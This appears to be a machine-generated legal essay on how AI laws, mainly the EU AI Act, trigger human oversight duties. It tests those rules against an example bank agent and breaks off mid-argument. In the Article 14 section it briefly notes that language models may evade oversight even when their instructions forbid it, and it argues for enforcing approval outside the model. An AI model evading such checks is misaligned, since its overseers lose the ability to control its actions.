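# What triggers human oversight in AI law: the system, the decision or the action

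## Three kinds of trigger, and one agent to test them on

In laws about artificial intelligence (AI), human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct it, stop it, or approve its actions before they take effect. The European Union has written such duties into several laws, and the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea have rules of their own. These laws differ a good deal on when the duty begins. Some attach it to a type of system, so the same rules cover everything that system does. Others attach it to decisions that seriously affect someone's life, and a few reserve particular acts for a human. The difference mattered less when each system did one job, such as credit scoring. An AI agent may do several unrelated jobs in a morning, so what triggers the duty determines which of them a person must oversee.

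### Agents and their actions

Until a few years ago, most people knew AI models as chatbots, which take a question and return text. AI products now write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of steps and carries them out using software tools, with little human involvement along the way. A tool is any outside program the model can use, such as a web browser, calendar, database or payment service.

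The EU AI Act has no legal category of "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design, and they argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They identify five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents range from those that wait for confirmation before every action to those that never wait. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) uses a somewhat narrower definition in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), reserving the term for AI systems that use language models to meet a goal. The difference matters little for oversight,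 because both accounts include the power to act on the outside world.

In an example from the AEPD, an agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, looks into hotels, exchange rates, transport and weather, chooses an itinerary, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. Most of those steps only gather information. An *action* is one step by which an agent changes something outside itself, such as sending a message, moving money or deleting a record. Buying the tickets is therefore an action, but checking the forecast is not. The distinction is less clear when a query contains personal data. The AEPD describes calls to outside services as partial outputs, which the user may never notice and which can reveal something about the people concerned. If a query gives a customer's name to a website, it makes sense to count it as an action because the website now holds the name.

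Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 individual tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of the company's business customers and developers. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not see what checks its customers had built downstream. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so a bank's agent would show a different mix of actions.

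Still, the unevenness explains the appeal of *action-tiered approval*, in which low-stakes actions run freely and a person must first approve high-stakes or irreversible ones. The AEPD recommends something close to this in its guidance, which proposes checkpoints for human approval before high-impact or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database unrelated to its task. Users could add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Whether the law requires or even allows such a scheme depends on how each oversight duty is structured.

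### The parts of an oversight duty

A duty of human oversight has five parts: a trigger, a duty-holder, a power, a time and a sanction. The *trigger* is the fact that makes the duty apply.

The duty-holder is whoever must comply. Under the AI Act this is usually the provider or the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. If a software company sells an agent to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Someone who uses an agent for private errands is neither. Other laws use different terms. Under the General Data Protection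 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The power is what the overseeing person must be able to do: understand an output, override it, halt the system, or take the decision personally. These demands are very different, and naming someone as the overseer doesn't meet any of them. The AEPD suggests checking whether the person has the authority to change the outcome, the training to judge it, independence from pressure, the necessary information, and enough time for each decision.

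Human oversight can differ in timing. *Prior approval* means that a person must agree before the action takes effect. In live supervision, someone watches the system run and can interrupt it. *Later review* means that a person looks at the matter after it has taken effect, often on request. Timing matters most when nobody can undo the action. A later reviewer may be able to reverse a loan refusal, but can't recall an e-mail sent to the wrong address.

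The sanction is the consequence if the duty-holder fails, such as a fine, compensation or an order to stop. Guidance may describe excellent oversight without carrying a sanction of its own. For example, the AEPD's checkpoints are measures an organisation could adopt, but a regulator who wanted to punish their absence would have to rely on a duty in the GDPR itself.

### System, decision, action

Under a *system-based trigger*, the duty applies because the AI system belongs to a legal class, such as "high-risk". The standard example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026). Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, the most heavily regulated class that the Act permits. The duty does not yet apply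 to many of these systems, because an amending law postponed the date for stand-alone ones, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

Under a *decision-based trigger*, the duty applies because a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it is based solely on automated processing.

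Under an *action-based trigger*, the duty applies when a specific act is about to happen, whatever system performs it. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, only a human may decide to suspend the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform.

Suspending an account is also a decision with serious effects, so the last two kinds of trigger can overlap. They differ in what someone must establish before the duty applies. Under a decision-based trigger, someone must judge how seriously the outcome affects the person. An action-based trigger requires only identifying the act, so it covers a one-hour suspension as well as a year-long one, unless the law provides otherwise.

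The kind of trigger does not determine whether a law requires approval in advance or general supervision. Article 14 provides that the people who oversee any high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override its output and to stop it. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, the same article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The class of the system triggers both duties, but the first is a standing power to intervene and the second is prior approval of a particular step.

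The Platform Work Directive also shows that a trigger fixes which events a duty covers, while the legislator decides separately what the person must do and when. Under the directive, a human must take the decision to suspend a worker, and the same suspension lets the worker ask the platform for a review afterwards, with a written reply due within two weeks. The GDPR's right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions resembles that review, but a different fact triggers it.

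### One morning at a small bank

Suppose a small bank in the EU has bought an agent from a software company and connected it to the bank's complaints inbox, recruitment files, lending system, e-mail, payment system and servers. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. In one morning the agent does seven things.

| | What the agent does | Who suffers from a mistake | Whether the bank can undo it |
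|---|---|---|---|
| A | Summarises a complaint and files the summary for staff | The customer, if staff rely on a bad summary | Yes; staff can reread the complaint |
| B | Ranks job applicants | Applicants low on the list, who may never learn why | Yes, until the bank acts on the list |
| C | Refuses a consumer loan | The applicant | Partly; the bank can reconsider, but the purchase may have fallen through |
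| D | E-mails a customer's file to an outside accountant | The customer | No, once the accountant has read it |
| E | Sends €480 from a customer's account to a new payee | The customer or the bank | Only if it can get the money back from the payee |
| F | Deletes a table of the live ("production") database that holds no personal data | The bank, and anyone who depends on the service behind it | Only from a backup |
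| G | Deploys a code change to the payment system | Potentially every customer | The code, yes; the payments that failed meanwhile, not always |

Nannini and colleagues give examples of irreversible actions that match actions D to G almost item for item: e-mails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to production databases and code released to live systems. The AEPD's examples (permanent deletion, communications and payments) cover D, E and F. The refused loan, which a lawyer would probably notice first, is on neither list of irreversible actions, because reversibility is a separate scale from stakes.

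According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the domain in which it works, the type of external action it performs, and whose rights the action affects. Each of the three triggers relies on one of these variables and largely disregards the other two, so the triggers give different results for the seven actions.

A system-based trigger depends on whether the legal class covers the agent as a whole. If it does, the complaint summary formally comes under the same duty as the code change. Otherwise, the duty applies to none of the seven. Nannini and colleagues point out that identical technology can be classified very differently, since an agent that screens CVs is high-risk and one that summarises meeting notes is not. The bank's agent does both kinds of work in the same morning.

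A decision-based trigger covers the refused loan (C) and perhaps the ranking (B), depending on what the bank does with the list. It fits the other actions badly. The payment takes €480 out of somebody's account, but it is hard to describe as a decision about that person. The AEPD treats e-mailing information as separate from an Article 22 decision, though it warns of the risk to confidentiality. The code change isn't directed at any particular person, but it could stop every customer of the bank from paying the rent.

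An action-based trigger covers only the actions the legislator thought to name. A rule on payments to new payees would catch E without any argument about how serious €480 is, but it would not cover the deleted table. A list of every act that might go badly wrong would be very long.

Reversibility now appears in policy advice in Brussels, but as a property of deployments rather than individual actions. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that two groups advising the European Commission on science and ethics called in November 2026 for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where deployments are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The bank has one deployment, so this advice does not by itself distinguish the summary from the payment.

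### Four possible verdicts

Suppose the bank adopts action-tiered approval. The agent files its complaint summaries unsupervised, but a staff member must agree before it sends money to a new payee or touches the payment system. A legal provision can relate to such a scheme in four ways.

A provision *requires* the scheme if its own text makes prior approval depend on the stakes or the reversibility of the action. It *accommodates* the scheme if its text does not demand one but the scheme can satisfy it. A general duty to keep risks under control would often accommodate the scheme, because the bank could offer its approval tiers as evidence of compliance. A provision is *silent* if it does not apply to the action, or applies but has no bearing on whether a person must approve it. The bank may still adopt the scheme, but doing so would not help it show compliance with the provision, and dropping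 the scheme would not breach the provision.

A provision *conflicts* with the scheme if the bank cannot comply with both. Conflicts will mostly come from the tier that runs without human approval, because a law that requires a human decision in every case does not let the bank exempt small ones. Adding a human approval seldom breaks a law, unless a deadline is too short for a person to review the case.

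Each verdict covers one provision as applied to one action, and a single verdict rarely fits a whole statute. The same article might accommodate the scheme for the refused loan but not address the deleted table.

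## The class of the system as the trigger: the EU AI Act's high-risk list

A provider has to work out whether its system is high-risk, and so subject to Article 14 of the AI Act, before selling it. The classification therefore depends on what the system is for, whatever it later does. This causes little trouble for most software, such as a credit-scoring program with one fixed purpose. An agent's purpose is harder to define, so its classification can depend on the wording of the provider's sales material.

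### Two routes into the class

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or safety components of such products. The product must also need an assessment by an independent body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. A safety component is now a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't qualify, unless a malfunction would put health and safety at risk. A bank's inbox and payment system are not products of this kind, so the bank's agent does not become high-risk by this route.

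Article 6(2) deals with stand-alone systems and relies on Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under this provision, a system must be for a use that the annex names within one of these areas, and the list of uses is exhaustive.

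The fullest official account of how the list works is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, writes in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that national authorities will probably still start from them, so a provider who departs from them needs documented reasons. It also reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission had adopted one by early December, and details of the May draft may change.

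Two entries in the annex matter to the bank. One, under employment, is AI for recruiting or selecting people, which covers the ranking of applicants (action B). The other, under essential services, is AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, which covers the refused consumer loan (C). The loan is covered only because the borrower is a person. A system that scores companies from their balance sheets is not on the list. The European Commission considers this true even when the bank also checks the owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

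The other five actions have no entry. The nearest is critical infrastructure, which covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include banking, so it does not cover a code change to a payment system (G).

### A purpose fixed on paper

Article 3(12) defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Any use outside that purpose counts as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it. The provider classifies its own system on this basis, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the classification.

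Companies often present agents as assistants for almost any office task, and paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers such products. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

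Under this reading, a general office agent would be high-risk even at a firm that used it only to book meeting rooms. The legal basis is open to challenge because Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, whereas paragraph 12 infers a use from the provider's failure to rule it out. The Commission could answer that a provider that sells an agent for every task has thereby specified hiring. That answer is convincing for an agent advertised as able to do any office job, but weaker for one whose documents never mention hiring.

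Human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt them. If the software company built action-tiered approval into the agent, so that a recruiter had to approve every shortlist, the agent would still be high-risk. The degree of human involvement matters to the classification only as evidence that the system itself performs a minor task.

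A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose the bank replaced its single agent with three: one to extract facts from CVs, one to score them and one to draft interview invitations. The European Commission would assess the three as one system, even though the extraction agent might look harmless by itself, because their joint output influences a decision about an individual. The draft expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. It does not include functions that are genuinely separable and feed nothing into the high-risk decision.

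### Exceptions for minor tasks

Some systems have a purpose on the Annex III list but do little that could hurt anyone. Article 6(3) lets the provider take such a system out of the class if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level or detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed text.
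- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding a case.

All four cases are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. It treats putting visa documents into fixed folders as a procedural task, but not labelling them "useful" or "less useful", scoring them or ranking them. A system that recommends how to decide a particular case does more than preparatory work, even if an official makes the decision.

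The exceptions do not cover a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, however small its task. The Act takes the term *profiling* from the GDPR. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. The people profiled need not be those the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool checks a company's hiring for departures from past patterns. The exceptions might permit this, but the tool also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling, so it remains high-risk.

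These exceptions would not help the bank with its job applicants or its borrowers, because the agent ranks the applicants and has to evaluate people in both tasks. If the agent only filed applications under the right vacancy, the procedural exception might apply, but the draft is inconsistent about agents. One paragraph treats linked components as a single system only where they serve a high-risk purpose together. Another withholds the exceptions from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring a shared high-risk purpose. That paragraph also cites a passage on an unrelated subject, so its broader wording may be a drafting error.

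A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

Like the low-stakes tier of an approval scheme, the exceptions remove a burden from minor work, but they apply to whole systems. An agent that both files and ranks applications gets no exemption for the filing.

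### When the deployer changes the purpose

Suppose the software company sells its agent for correspondence and computer maintenance, and excludes hiring and lending throughout its documents. The agent is then not high-risk. If the bank connects it to the recruitment files and has it rank applicants, the bank takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25, which covers any deployer who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The article also covers anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

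This is a heavy burden for a small bank. A provider must be able to show that the system was properly designed, tested and documented, and the bank did none of that work. The European Union's 2026 amendments list what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company's careful exclusions therefore keep the agent out of the high-risk class and also free the company from having to help the bank if the bank ignores them.

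A manager can change an agent's purpose in a minute by granting it access to a folder and typing a request, whereas changing the purpose of conventional software usually takes a project that the legal department hears about. It isn't obvious that a single request amounts to modifying the intended purpose, though a standing instruction to rank every new applicant surely comes closer. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle what counts as a modification.

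### Duties that do not yet apply

None of these duties applies yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Union moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the classification rules in Article 6, the oversight requirements in Article 14 and the transfer of responsibility under Article 25.

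Even after those dates, a system that was already on the market when the rules began comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The date that matters is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so an unchanged copy of such a system bought in 2029 is also exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

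If the software company first sells its agent in November 2027, it could in principle avoid the regime for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. That seems unlikely to last, because agents depend on AI models that developers replace often, and it would be hard to argue that a new model with different abilities is an insignificant change.

### The bank's agent, sold in four ways

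The table shows how the agent would fare once the Annex III rules apply. In every row the technology is the same.

| How the software company sells it | What the bank uses it for | Class | Who has the provider's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| For recruitment, lending and office work | All seven actions | High-risk | The software company |
| For "any office task", with no consistent limits | Complaint summaries only | High-risk, if the Commission's draft is right | The software company |
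| For correspondence and maintenance, with hiring and lending clearly excluded | Summaries, e-mails, payments, deletions and code changes | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| The same, with the same exclusions | All seven actions | High-risk | The bank |

The trigger is over-inclusive in the row where the agent has all seven jobs and the software company sold it for them. The ranking and the loan put the whole agent in the high-risk class, including its complaint summaries. The provider must therefore manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight across the whole system, even though the summaries would have needed none of this in a separate product. Article 14 determines how much lighter the oversight of the summaries can be, but the duty applies to them regardless of their stakes.

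The Act gives the provider a reason to sell the summariser separately, since doing so could reduce the burden. But covering the whole agent is easier to defend where its jobs share data or memory. If the agent summarises a customer's angry complaint and later refuses that customer a loan, the complaint may have affected the refusal. Rules that covered only the lending step would make such a link hard to find.

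Under-inclusion is the more serious defect, as the row with the clear exclusions shows. The agent in that row can send a customer's file to the wrong accountant, pay €480 to a fraudster, delete a production table and break the payment system. None of these actions makes it high-risk, because Annex III lists purposes. Two agents could hold the same passwords and delete the same table by the same mistake, and Article 14 would require human oversight of only the one that also ranks job applicants.

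A few duties apply to every provider and deployer. Article 4, as amended, requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI. Training might make an employee more careful about what an agent is allowed to delete, but the article does not require anyone to approve the deletion.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act did not close this gap. The new Annex XIV includes "agentic AI" in a code for emerging technologies. The code helps specify which kinds of AI an independent assessment body is competent to examine. It creates no duty of oversight and does not make any agent high-risk.

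### The case for classifying whole systems

The law could instead require approval whenever an agent is about to do something dangerous, whatever the class of the system. This would cover the case of the deleted table, but it would lose several advantages of a system-based trigger.

The EU AI Act's exhaustive list of high-risk uses lets a provider know what the law requires while it is still designing an agent. The provider also controls most of the evidence about the agent's purpose, because it writes the documents that define that purpose. If duties arose only when an agent was about to act, the provider would have to guess which ones its customers' instructions would trigger.

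Certainty matters because much of oversight has to be built into the system. A bank can tell an employee to watch the agent, but it can't easily add a reliable stop button, a readable log or a pause before payments to a product that lacks them. The European Commission stresses that a high-risk system must conform when it goes on the market or into service, even if no one has used it yet. Even a rule about particular acts would need a similar design duty, or the system might give the person with the power to approve those acts no way to do so.

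Testing in advance also reveals harms that approval of single actions would miss. If the agent ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each ranking may look reasonable on its own. The bias becomes visible only over hundreds of applicants, so a recruiter who approves the lists one at a time is unlikely to notice it. A system-based trigger is better than an action-based one for defects like this, which lie in how the system behaves across many cases.

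Finally, the system has one accountable provider. When Article 25 makes the bank the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that particular system, so an authority doesn't have to choose between two companies that blame each other. This is very useful when an agent calls tools from five suppliers in one session.

All of these advantages assume that the provider can state what the system is for. That is easy for a credit-scoring program but harder for an agent that takes on whatever its user asks. The Act leaves the agent's provider two workable ways to regain certainty. It can accept the high-risk class for everything, or exclude the listed uses and hope that customers respect the exclusion. Neither option depends on how dangerous the agent's actions are, so the advantages of classification are a reason to keep a system-based trigger for design and testing, but a poor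 reason to rely on it alone for approval.

### South Korea's "high-impact" class

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also attaches oversight to a class of system. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. The areas include energy, medical devices, transport, and decisions that have a major impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as those on employment and loans. Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it.

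South Korea's Act is brief, and the science ministry's guidelines supply most of the detail. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains their two-step test. The business first checks whether the system operates in a listed area, and then whether its potential impact is significant. In many sectors, the second answer depends largely on human review. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if the reviewer only approves the output as a formality.

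The two jurisdictions would therefore classify the bank's applicant-ranking agent differently. In the EU it is high-risk however carefully a recruiter checks the list, but in South Korea it would normally fall outside the class if a recruiter really made the decision. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT's guidelines confine the hiring category to fully automated hiring, and that the ministry thought few systems other than highly automated cars currently met the definition. The ministry adopted a revised version of the guidelines a week after the one Park describes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

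The Korean approach gives companies an incentive to put a person in charge of serious decisions, because doing so also frees them from the duties on risk management, explanations and documentation. The EU offers no such incentive. The drawback of the Korean approach is that the duty of human supervision applies mainly to systems whose decisions no person makes, while a system with a human reviewer leaves the class and is no longer subject to the rules that might have kept the review genuine. The company also makes its assessment before deployment, when nobody knows whether reviewers will still be reading the files six months later.

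For systems that remain classed as high-risk, the supervision duty allows approval requirements that vary with the action. According to Eichen's description of the guidelines, developers must build in an emergency stop and set criteria for when people should intervene. The businesses that supply the AI to users must apply those criteria and be able to pause or disable the system. A developer could base the criteria on an action's stakes and whether it can be reversed.

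It is less clear who would owe this duty for the bank's agent. According to Park, the ministry counts a company that only deploys an AI system as a "user", whom the Act protects and does not regulate. So when a firm buys a hiring tool, the Act protects the firm, and most of the Act's duties do nothing for the job applicant. On that view, the software company would owe the supervision duty and the bank would not. Eichen describes the regulated group somewhat more broadly, including businesses that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services, which might cover a bank that lends through an agent.

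The sanctions are mild in either case. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a one-year grace period during which it would investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Park expects amendments because the presidential council on AI strategy has called for lawmakers to fix the Act's structural flaws.

Unlike the EU's list, the Korean test includes whether harm is recoverable among the factors that can affect the class of a system that makes consequential decisions about people. But the business considers this once, for the system as a whole, and only if the system operates in a listed area. A maintenance agent that deletes a bank's production table would fall outside those areas, so the business would not consider whether the harm was recoverable.

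## What Article 14 requires, and whether approval by action satisfies it

Suppose the software company sold the bank its agent for use in recruitment, lending and office work. The agent is then high-risk, and from December 2027 Article 14 of the EU AI Act will cover all seven of its actions. The bank wants to run it under action-tiered approval. Article 14 does not mention this arrangement, so whether it is legal depends on how one reads a few general phrases about overseeing systems.

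### What the provider must make possible

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively", but the Act sets no threshold for effectiveness. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a tester can check documentation or accuracy against a standard or a checklist, but these methods work poorly for testing whether oversight is effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed duties.

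Under Article 14(2), human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. These risks do not include losses that fall only on the bank.

Article 14(3) lets the provider build an oversight measure into the system where technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Approval could take either form. The software company could program the agent to pause before every loan refusal, or write in the instructions that a loan officer must check refusals before they go out.

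The built-in pause is more dependable, but only if the agent cannot bypass it. According to the passage from the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that the system cannot override. Instructing the agent to ask first does not create such a constraint. Nannini and colleagues point out that a language model may have learned to evade oversight, from examples in its training text or because its training rewarded evasion, and may do so even when its instructions clearly forbid it. The software between the agent and the lending system should therefore enforce the pause by blocking any refusal that a person has not approved.

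Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to a loan refusal, and its last column shows how far a yes-or-no prompt alone would enable each one.

| What the overseer must be able to do | For a loan refusal, for example | Does a yes-or-no prompt provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent is unreliable for people with irregular incomes | No |
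| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Notice having agreed with the last fifty refusals | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | See which facts led to the refusal | Only if the prompt shows them |
| Decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant the loan, or decide the case without the agent | Yes, for that refusal |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halt all lending decisions when refusals start to look wrong | No |

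A loan officer who sees only the words "Refuse this application?" can override the agent but has no basis for deciding whether to. An approval step can therefore meet only part of what Article 14 requires. Approval is compulsory only under Article 14(5), which requires people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

### What the bank must do with it

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions (paragraph 1). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2). It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and suspend it if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights (paragraph 5).

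No paragraph of Article 14 plainly states that the deployer must oversee the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that providers must design for oversight and explain how to carry it out, but that deployers need not put the measures into practice. On that view, the software company could recommend that a person approve every refusal, and the bank could ignore the recommendation.

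The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło rejects the same reading in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, though he calls the drafting defective. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that follows the instructions has to apply them. Article 27 also makes some deployers describe how they carry out human oversight, which would be odd if they were free not to. His reading is better because Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that the deployer will implement them.

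Even so, the bank's duty depends largely on the provider's instructions, so the provider has most of the say over which actions need a person's approval. If the instructions require a loan officer to approve refusals, the bank breaches Article 26(1) by switching that step off. If they only advise someone to monitor the results, the bank may add an approval step but probably doesn't have to.

Financial institutions, including banks, fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still follow the instructions and assign competent people, so a bank could not skip an approval step that the instructions require.

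### The argument from proportionality

The case for approval by action has two premises and a conclusion:

- Article 14 asks for oversight in proportion to risk.
- An agent's risk varies from one action to the next.
- So the oversight may vary from one action to the next, with prior approval for dangerous actions and something lighter for the rest.

The wording of Article 14 is a problem for the appeal to proportion. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use of the high ...", which refers to the system rather than to individual acts. The Act as a whole works in much the same way. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes four tiers of AI system, each with a proportionate level of regulation. On a strict reading, the software company would therefore assess how risky its agent is overall and choose one level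 of oversight to match. Since the agent can refuse loans, that level would be high, and it would apply to the complaint summaries as well.

Other parts of the Act suggest that oversight can apply at a finer scale than the whole system. One of the five abilities is to override the system "in any particular situation", which can hardly mean once for the whole system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce both the remaining risk from "each hazard" and the overall risk of the system to an acceptable level. An agent's hazards correspond closely to the things it can do, such as refusing a loan or sending out a file. Article 14(2) treats human oversight as one way to reduce the risks that remain after the other safeguards. Since the provider has to judge risk hazard by hazard, it makes sense to let it apply oversight to the particular hazards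 that need it.

A single level of oversight would also serve the Act's purpose badly. If the provider set the level for the riskiest action, staff would spend too much time approving summaries, and if it set the level for the average action, refusals would get too little attention. Because the system's risks vary by action, oversight that varies with them is commensurate with the risks of the system. The grammatical objection shows that Article 14 does not require oversight to be graded by action, but it does not show that the Article forbids it.

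Article 9 also requires providers to address risks through design before relying on controls such as approval. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot eliminate. So before deciding who should approve an action, the software company has to consider whether the agent needs the power to perform it, because an action the agent can't perform needs no approval. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that summarises someone's e-mail needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

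#### Which risks count

An agent's risk varies by action, but the bank's order of those actions by risk may differ from the Act's. A bank would naturally sort them by how much money it could lose. Deleting the production table (F) would then come near the top, and ranking the job applicants (B) would come near the bottom because the agent can redo a ranking in seconds.

Article 14 nearly reverses that order. The table holds no personal data, so its loss matters under Article 14(2) only if the resulting failure harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the bank only loses a day's work, the article has no real bearing on whether anyone had to approve the deletion. The ranking can discriminate against applicants, which is a fundamental-rights risk even if the bank can easily redo it. E-mailing a customer's file to an outsider (D) is also a fundamental-rights risk because it endangers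 the customer's privacy. A strict approval scheme designed to protect the bank's finances could therefore fail to address the risks that Article 14 covers.

#### What the free tier still needs

Oversight may vary only if the lowest tier still has some. Writing in *In Principle*, Wojdyło reads proportionality as allowing the intensity of oversight to change. For example, a provider might have people check a low-risk system at intervals and watch a highly autonomous one constantly. But Wojdyło warns against using the word "appropriate" to drop one of the five abilities just because it doesn't suit the system's architecture. If the two conflict, the provider should usually change the architecture, even if that means losing some speed.

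For the bank, "runs freely" can therefore mean that the agent acts without prior approval, but not without oversight. Staff must still be able to see what the agent has filed, correct it and stop the agent. This needn't take much extra work, because the European Commission's *Article 12* already requires providers to make high-risk systems record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor them. Under the same article, only remote biometric identification systems must log who checked a result. The agent's log could lawfully omit who approved a refusal, although the bank would then find it hard to prove that anybody did.

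### Approval before an action nobody can undo

Article 14(4) requires that a person be *able* to override an output. A loan officer who can open any refusal and reverse it has that ability, even if no one approved the refusal beforehand. If an output is reversible, Wojdyło would accept later review of selected cases, such as those applicants contest, and recommends periodically testing a sample of the others.

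That approach fails when nobody can reverse the effect. Conventional software usually leaves time to intervene, because the program displays a recommendation and the harm comes only when an employee acts on it. An agent can remove that time by acting itself. Once it calls the e-mail tool, the message goes out and nobody can "reverse the output".

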